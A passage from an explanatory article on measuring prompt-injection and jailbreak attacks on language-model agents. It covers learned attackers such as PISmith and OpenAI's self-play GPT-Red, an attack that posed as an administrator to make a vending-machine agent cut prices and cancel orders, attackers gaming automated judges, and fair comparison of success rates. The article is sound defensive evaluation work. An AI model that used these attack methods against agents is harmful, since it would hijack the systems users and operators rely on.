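where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, and ES is the score for how well the known tactics explain it. Rewording a known tactic leaves ES near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The program rebuilds the list of tactics during training and keeps the old ones. With a list that never changed, the attacker could find one new tactic and repeat it. With a list of recent tactics only, it could go back to old ones after a while.

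This attacker reached a coverage score of about 0.6 on Qwen and still broke 70.5% of the training cases, so the variety didn't reduce its success. Training on its attacks gave the best result in every row of the table. Its collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen, though PISmith's results suggest that size alone wouldn't explain the improvement.

The researchers combined these attacks with a new training method for the defence and tested the result on three models. TAP and the search attack broke at most 10% of the 40 cases. On Qwen3.6-27B, the search attack broke 5%, compared with 30% for SecOPD. However, a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks in these tests, and nobody trained a new attacker against the finished defences. Lipeng He and colleagues suspect that such an attacker might face the cold-start problem again, with too few successes to learn from.

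### GPT-Red and self-play

Another way to discourage repetition is to let the defence learn during the attacker's training, so that a tactic stops working once the defence has learned to resist it. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, its largest learned attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used earlier attackers, also trained by reinforcement learning, on its browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the newer system works. All the results come from OpenAI itself.

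GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls its training the largest documented training run for safety, and it took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red, the attacker, trains at the same time as a group of defenders, an arrangement known as self-play.

1. The program picks a task, such as a coding job or a web search, and one of the defenders.
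2. It picks the part of the material that the attacker may edit, usually a single tool response, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It can do this several times before it submits a final version.
4. Automated checks reject attacks that break the threat model, which earn a reward of 0.
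5. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. The program updates both.

In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a tactic and recovered when the attacker found another. These defenders were also more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn.

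Self-play alone didn't prevent mode collapse. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on one class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues added many defenders that were robust to different attacks, so that no single tactic would work on all of them. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. The claim that the final GPT-Red's attacks are very diverse is based on reading them rather than measuring their diversity.

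OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on its own copy of a public prompt-injection competition from 2025, using GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Both the setup and GPT-Red's training contributed to that gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack, and much better once it could try its attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

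GPT-Red also worked against at least one live system. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which sets prices and takes orders over Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

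GPT-Red's main purpose was to make GPT-5.6 more robust by supplying attacks for its training. Earlier versions had done the same for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the post. One of those versions found that text written to look like the model's own reasoning could hijack GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Such attacks work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

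### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A direct injection comes in a message from the user or developer, rather than in an email or web page, and tries to override higher-priority instructions. The figure is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in environments that OpenAI had kept out of training.

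The low figure measures GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on, so the test is much like testing a defence on the fixed list it was tuned to. However, GPT-Red writes new text each time, so GPT-5.6 can't pass by memorising its attacks. The figure is therefore good evidence that the training generalised to new attacks by GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence about attackers that tend to use other methods.

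OpenAI also ran harder tests. In one, it sorted GPT-Red attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In others, it tested the model on data held back from training, either one dataset from each area or all of agentic coding. Across these tests of indirect injections, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, though some of the recorded failures were scoring errors. OpenAI's own failure rates for GPT-5.6 therefore range from 0.05% to nearly 50%, depending on the attacks used.

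In all of these tests, the attacks still came from GPT-Red. When OpenAI reran the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition, none worked on GPT-5.6, though one was wrongly scored as a success. Those attacks came from a different source, but they were a fixed list written before GPT-5.6 existed.

An independent attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained on a series of targets broke 45% of AgentDyn's cases on GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts. This is much higher than OpenAI's 0.05% but doesn't contradict it, because the tests differ in almost every way. Terra is less robust than Sol, the attacks were hidden in outside material rather than in the user's message, the benchmark was public, and each case allowed ten attempts. At 0.05% per attempt, ten independent attempts would break about 0.5% of cases.

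The same attacker's 7.3% result on Sol removes one of these differences. The attacker had only 4 billion parameters and was far less capable than GPT-Red. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.6's training had not covered the attacker's tactics well, although the change of benchmark and attack type could also explain some of the result.

The Go experiments, which kept more of the conditions the same, point in the same direction. The program hardened over nine rounds usually beat the adversaries it had trained against but often lost to a newly trained one. When it attacks GPT-5.6, GPT-Red falls somewhere between these two kinds of attacker. It can revise its attacks during a session, so it adapts to the model. But it was trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and has had no chance to learn which new tactics work on the finished GPT-5.6.

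A developer who hardens the email assistant with one learned attacker therefore needs another for the final test. Holding back some of the first attacker's emails isn't enough, because they come from the same distribution as the emails used in training. The new attacker should train against the finished assistant, and none of its attacks should have been used to train the assistant. It should preferably start from a different language model and different instructions, since two attackers with the same starting point may well settle on the same tactics.

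The hardened assistant will probably block the new attacker's early attempts, so the attacker may have to train on easier targets first. Once the developer uses its successful attacks to train the next version of the assistant, they will need another new attacker to test that version.

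## What makes a comparison between attacks fair

The developer of the email assistant now has attack success rates from random emails, a list of known injections, a search and a learned attacker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published rankings of attacks by such rates don't follow from the numbers. In their view, two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

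Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreaks of Llama 2 13B. A gradient attack, which adds an optimised suffix to the request, succeeded 31% of the time. Huang and colleagues' own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's settings, such as how randomly it picks words, succeeded 89% of the time. But the gradient attack got one reply per request, while the other method collected 392 and used a scoring program to pick the most promising. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 was harmful. The two success rates therefore can't show which method is better.

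Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend this criticism to tests that only look for examples of failure, where one real success is enough. The choices below matter when someone claims that one attack is stronger than another, or that one defence is safer than another.

### Attempts

In tests on MetaSecAlign 8B by Yin and colleagues, known templates succeeded 7% of the time, averaged over 13 benchmarks. Their results table puts this 7% in the same row as two figures for PISmith, 100% for ten attempts and 87% for one. Only the 87% is comparable. If an attack has an independent 7% chance on every try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

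$$1-(1-0.07)^{10}\approx 52\%.$$

A reader who compares one attack's ASR@1 with another's ASR@10 could therefore mistake nine extra attempts for a better method.

Crediting the templates with 52% would be just as wrong, because a template is the same text each time. If it always works on seven cases in a hundred and never on the rest, sending it ten times still succeeds on only those seven. Even attackers that write new text for every attempt succeed far less often than the formula predicts, because some cases are harder than others. Plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of single attempts and reached 13% with ten, where the formula gives 40%. RL-Hammer rose from 48% with one attempt to 70% with ten, where the formula gives 99.9%.

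A fair test gives every attack the same number of attempts. Ten attempts with a fixed suite should use ten different templates. The test should also include a plain request sent equally often, because repetition alone can produce many successes. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each given about 50 attempts per request, with plain requests sent once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each with the model's randomness turned up, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repetition.

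More randomness can help an attacker even when it doesn't raise the average success rate of a single attempt. In another experiment, the single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, while the success rate over 49 attempts climbed steadily as randomness increased. The added randomness gave some requests a small chance of success where they had practically none before, and a small chance on each attempt becomes a large one over many attempts.

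### Cost

Suppose a learned attacker spends $T$ queries on training and $k$ on each of $n$ test cases. Its total is $T+kn$, so a search that treats each case separately has an equal budget if it may spend

$$\frac{T}{n}+k$$

queries per case. For PISmith's tests on 1,700 cases, that is about 19. PAIR and Strategy both used more than twice as many and still lost. But with only 100 test cases, the same rule would have allowed each search 160 queries per case, and the gap might have been smaller. A claim that one method wins at equal cost therefore needs to state the number of cases.

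Testers should also report training and test queries separately, because only the test queries have to reach the real target, where they might alert someone. RL-Hammer used 47,000 queries in total and PISmith used 32,000, but about half of RL-Hammer's 30,000 training queries went to an undefended Llama model that an attacker could run privately.

A comparison that gives two methods the same number of queries can still favour one if the other uses its queries badly. Nasr and colleagues gave their search a single run of up to 800 queries per scenario. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and results varied a lot between runs. They expect several independent runs to do much better, so a tester with 800 queries might get more from four runs of 200.

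Human attempts are even harder to put on the same scale. People take longer over each prompt, and an open competition attracts beginners as well as experts. Nasr and colleagues' competition also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge and deducted points for length, so participants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Every version that failed lowered the share of successful submissions. That share is therefore a poor measure of how often a skilled person who wanted only to break in would succeed.

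### Access

The stranger who emails the assistant knows the attack worked if the security code arrives. If it doesn't, the stranger can't tell whether the filter caught the email or the user never asked for a summary. Someone who tries to jailbreak a public chatbot gets much more feedback, because they can read every reply. Most of the attackers in Yin and colleagues' tests had this kind of access, which is more than the stranger would have unless they could practise elsewhere.

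In Nasr and colleagues' tests on filters, the search also received each filter's verdict and confidence score. With the score, an attacker can tell that a rewritten email came closer to passing, even if the filter still blocked it. An outsider can get such scores from an open filter like PromptGuard by downloading it. If the email assistant uses a private filter and never reveals its scores, an attack that relied on them tests what could happen after a leak.

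The learned attacker had more access than its name suggests. Against StruQ, its score was based on the probability the target model assigned to the phrase the attacker wanted it to write. Against Data Sentinel, part of the score was based on the probability the detecting model assigned to the secret key. An attacker would need more than the models' outputs to compute either score. A private copy of the model and the defence would be enough, and would also let the attacker choose the key for the practice runs.

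For many systems, an attacker can realistically get a copy to practice on. Anyone can run an open-weight model, and an attacker can open an account with a commercial email assistant and send injections to their own inbox. But the provider may notice and suspend the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out commercial models partly because harmful requests often got the researchers' accounts suspended. A threat model that allows practice on a commercial product should include the number of attempts an attacker can make before losing the account.

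When two attacks have different access, the tester can run both at the lower level of access or report the difference in success rates as the value of the extra information. Nasr and colleagues reported this difference for MELON, where knowledge of the defence raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%.

### Tasks and goals

A per-case search refines its attack on the same case it is scored on. This is fair if the question is whether an attacker with feedback can break that case. Testing a learned attacker on cases it has never seen measures whether what it learned generalizes. For that test, both the user's tasks and the attacker's goals should be absent from its training. For example, an attacker that has practised stealing security codes from a user's mail may have learned something useful only for that theft.

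Published tests often hold out less than this. For AgentDojo, Yin and colleagues trained the attacker, PISmith, on seven of the 14 attacker goals in the office workspace, combined with all of the workspace's user tasks. They then tested it on the full benchmark, so the score combines cases it had trained on with new ones. A separate score for the other three environments would show how well the attacker generalises.

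Fixed suites can have a similar problem when someone picks the best template after seeing the results. Suppose 50 templates each work on 10% of cases, independently of one another, and a tester tries them all on the same 20 cases. There is an 89% chance that at least one template works on five or more, an apparent success rate of at least 25%. On new cases, that template would still work only about 10% of the time. The tester should choose the template on one set of cases and report its success rate on another.

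The attacker's goals also have to be possible and harmful. When Nasr and colleagues tested the Protect AI filter, it sometimes flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it. They left those goals out, since no injection could have achieved them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that most requests in the "political activities" category of Chu and colleagues' jailbreak tests weren't clearly harmful. The category had success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared its ten requests with the OpenAI policy the requests were meant to violate. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could help with something.

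### The judge

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The success rate that the tester should expect to see is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both systems with equal accuracy. In their example, both systems fail half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On one system, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

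Changing the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded has reversed the ranking of two models. In results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave their jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

False positives matter most when the defence is strong. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human verdicts on 279 samples. The judge wrongly labelled as violations 15 of the 157 samples that people considered safe, or 9.6%, and missed 18 of the 122 violations, or 14.8%. If an attack worked 1% of the time, this judge would report a success rate of about 10%. Over ten attempts per case, it would report at least one success in 63% of cases even if the attack never worked, assuming its errors were independent.

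A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for $\alpha$. *ATTCK-R* does this and puts its attack's true success rate between 68% and 73%. That range looks too narrow, because sampling error in 279 labels alone adds an uncertainty of about six points either way. The correction is of little use when the true success rate is near zero, because a small error in the estimated FPR can be larger than that rate.

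#### What training does to judge errors

A learned attacker can find and exploit the judge's mistakes, which a fixed suite triggers only by chance. Suppose 0.1% of an untrained attacker's attempts really work and the judge wrongly accepts another 1%. A fixed suite with the same mix would have a reported success rate of 1.1%. Training rewards real and false successes equally. If both become more common in the same proportion, then by the time the judge accepts 99% of attempts, 9% of all attempts really work and 90% are the judge's errors. The attacker really succeeds 90 times as often as before, but it still fails about nine times out of ten. Mode collapse could make this worse by crowding out the rarer real successes.

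Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker exploit its score in this way against StruQ. It raised the probability of its target phrase by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to continue repetition, so the higher score wasn't evidence of a weakness in the defence. The researchers checked every reported success by hand, so such tricks shouldn't inflate their published success rates.

An attack doesn't need training to benefit from a weak judge. Best-of-N jailbreaking gives the judge up to 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. It reports that four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and that Best-of-N benefited especially from false positives. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the replies harmful, though it swaps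 the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

These judges probably do better than a coin flip in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The finding is still troubling for attack research, because success rates are based on flagged replies. It doesn't undermine Hughes and colleagues' results for Best-of-N, because people checked those.

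The study suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted attacks that are real. In the example above, the precision is one in 11, which corrects the reported 99% to 9%. For a learned attacker, precision is best measured on attacks from the end of training, when the attacker has had the most opportunity to exploit the judge. Checking the attacks with a second judge that wasn't used in training takes less work, but that judge may share the first one's weaknesses.

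#### Checking what happened

On 13 of the 14 benchmarks used to test PISmith, GPT-4o-mini judged whether a response followed the injected instruction, and it was prompted to accept responses that followed the main intent without matching every detail. Lenient judging can't explain PISmith's whole advantage, because PISmith also kept a large lead on AgentDojo, where code checks the outcome. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded there in 62% of single attempts, compared with 23% for the best template.

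Success checks written in code can also be wrong. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes failed, and people had to judge the submissions that participants appealed. Participants have no reason to appeal when a failed attack is counted as a success, so testers should also read a sample of the successes.

### What the defence costs its users

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%. Any report on a defence therefore also needs to include how useful the assistant is when it is not under attack. Yin and colleagues measured this for seven defences on Qwen3-4B, and their results for Data Sentinel show why an average is not enough.

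| Benchmark | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Data Sentinel | PISmith ASR@1, no defence | PISmith ASR@1, Data Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions (SQuAD v2) | 100% | 99% | 98% | 83% |
| Questions on research papers (Qasper) | 28% | 4% | 87% | 3% |
| Finding a passage in a long text | 100% | 8% | 76% | 2% |
| Average of 13 benchmarks | 74% | 55% | 92% | 52% |

Data Sentinel let most attacks through on short questions, and on the two kinds of long text it blocked nearly everything, harmless or not. Averaging these results makes it seem to stop a good share of attacks with a moderate loss of ordinary performance. The low attack success rates in the middle rows would not help a developer who needs an assistant for long documents. The defences that reduced ordinary performance least, such as Prompt Sandwiching and PromptArmor, left it at 74% and PISmith's success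 rate at 91% or 92%.

How much a defence reduces usefulness also depends on the model. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adding Spotlighting to Llama 3.3 70B cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed from 57% to 39%, while the search attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 99%. Spotlighting didn't reduce the usefulness of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini.

### Small test sets

Nasr and colleagues' search attacked 80 AgentDojo cases, so Spotlighting's 1% against the fixed attack is a single case. For a success rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, a good 95% confidence interval is Wilson's,

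$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

| Result | Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack on Spotlighting, 1% | 80 | 0.2% to 7% |
| Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, 71% | 80 | 61% to 80% |
| Search on the scenarios shared with people, 69% | 29 | 51% to 83% |

The best individual participant succeeded in 75% of those 29 scenarios, about two more scenarios than the search did. That difference is far too small to show that this person was the better attacker.

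A small test set can still reveal a large effect. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The interval for the difference runs from about 13 to 42 points, so Spotlighting probably made the search less successful on this model, although it had almost no effect on the other three models tested.

These intervals assume independent cases, but benchmarks build their cases by combining a few user tasks with a few goals. If one goal is unusually easy, it affects every case that contains it, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. Ten attempts on each of 100 cases also don't amount to 1,000 independent observations. The tester can account for this dependence by resampling whole cases, or whole goals, when computing the interval. The interval still leaves out variation between training runs, which the tester can measure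 only by training the attacker several times.

### Figures from AI developers

The companies that build the models also publish results from adaptive attackers, but these are hard to compare because they count success differently. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Google reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of cases within 150 attempts. If each GPT-Red attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, at least one of 150 attempts would succeed about 7% of the time. On that assumption, comparing both over 150 attempts reduces the gap from 800-fold to less than sixfold, and the attackers and tasks also differed.

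Shared test cases, such as those in IPI Arena, don't make the companies' results comparable either if each company uses different attacks. Some developers have relied on weaker tests that reuse a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 as an example.

An outsider can't learn much from such a figure unless the developer states who or what attacked, whether the attacker trained against this version of the model, how many attempts it had per case, what it could see, and which safeguards were on. The safeguards matter because a test measures the model alone if the outer filters are off, and the product customers use if they are on. The difference can be large, as PIGuard's effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. The same report should cover how useful the model remains. Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI reported no measurable loss of general capability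 from training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

### A worked report

Suppose the developer of the email assistant adds a new filter and wants to publish an honest evaluation of it. The numbers below are invented. The threat model is an attacker who knows how the filter works, can practise on their own account with the same assistant, and sees its replies but not the filter's scores. The attacker wants to make the assistant send out confidential information, and code checks whether it did.

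The developer sets aside 200 test cases with tasks and goals that no attacker has trained on. The learned attacker makes 15,000 practice attempts on other cases, and the filter has not been trained on any of its emails. The attacker then gets ten attempts per test case, which brings its total to 17,000 queries. A search also gets 17,000 queries, or 85 per test case. Ten experienced testers spend two days on 20 of the 200 cases.

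| Test | Result with the filter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ordinary tasks | 78% completed, 82% without the filter | loss of 1.5 to 6.5 points |
| 3,000 random injections | no successes | below 0.1% |
| Fixed suite, one attempt per case | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Search, 85 queries per case | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24% to 37% |
| Learned attacker, first attempt | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15% to 26% |
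| Learned attacker, ten attempts | 88 of 200 (44%) | 37% to 51% |
| Human testers | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% |

The ordinary tasks support the claim that the filter makes the assistant fail about one more task in 25. The random injections, by the rule of three, support the claim that fewer than one in a thousand emails from this generator would work. They don't measure how often emails that someone has written with care would work.

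The fixed suite supports the claim that the filter stops these known attacks, provided they still work without it. When the developer ran them on the unfiltered assistant, 60 of 200 succeeded.

The learned attacker's first-attempt rate applies to someone who practises in advance and sends one email. The ten-attempt rate applies to someone who can send ten. It is well below the 89% that ten independent tries at 20% would give, so some cases are much harder than others. At equal cost, the learned attacker beat the search by 14 points, with an interval from about 5 to 23. This result supports a claim only about these two attackers on 200 cases, because with fewer cases the search would have had more queries for each. The developer reads 50 of the learned attacker's successes and confirms that the information left the account in every one.

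The testers tried 20 cases and broke 14, including all nine that the learned attacker had broken. If people and the learned attacker were equally good, the five cases where their results differed would all favor the same side about 6% of the time by chance, so this is only modest evidence that people are better. The five extra breaks do prove that the learned attacker missed weaknesses.

When a customer asks how strong the filter is, the developer can say that it stops nearly all of the known attacks tested and causes about 4% of users' tasks to fail. An attacker who practises on a private account and sends ten emails can be expected to steal information in at least 44% of cases like those tested, give or take seven points. Skilled people succeeded in cases where this attacker failed, and the tests don't put an upper limit on how often a better attacker could succeed.
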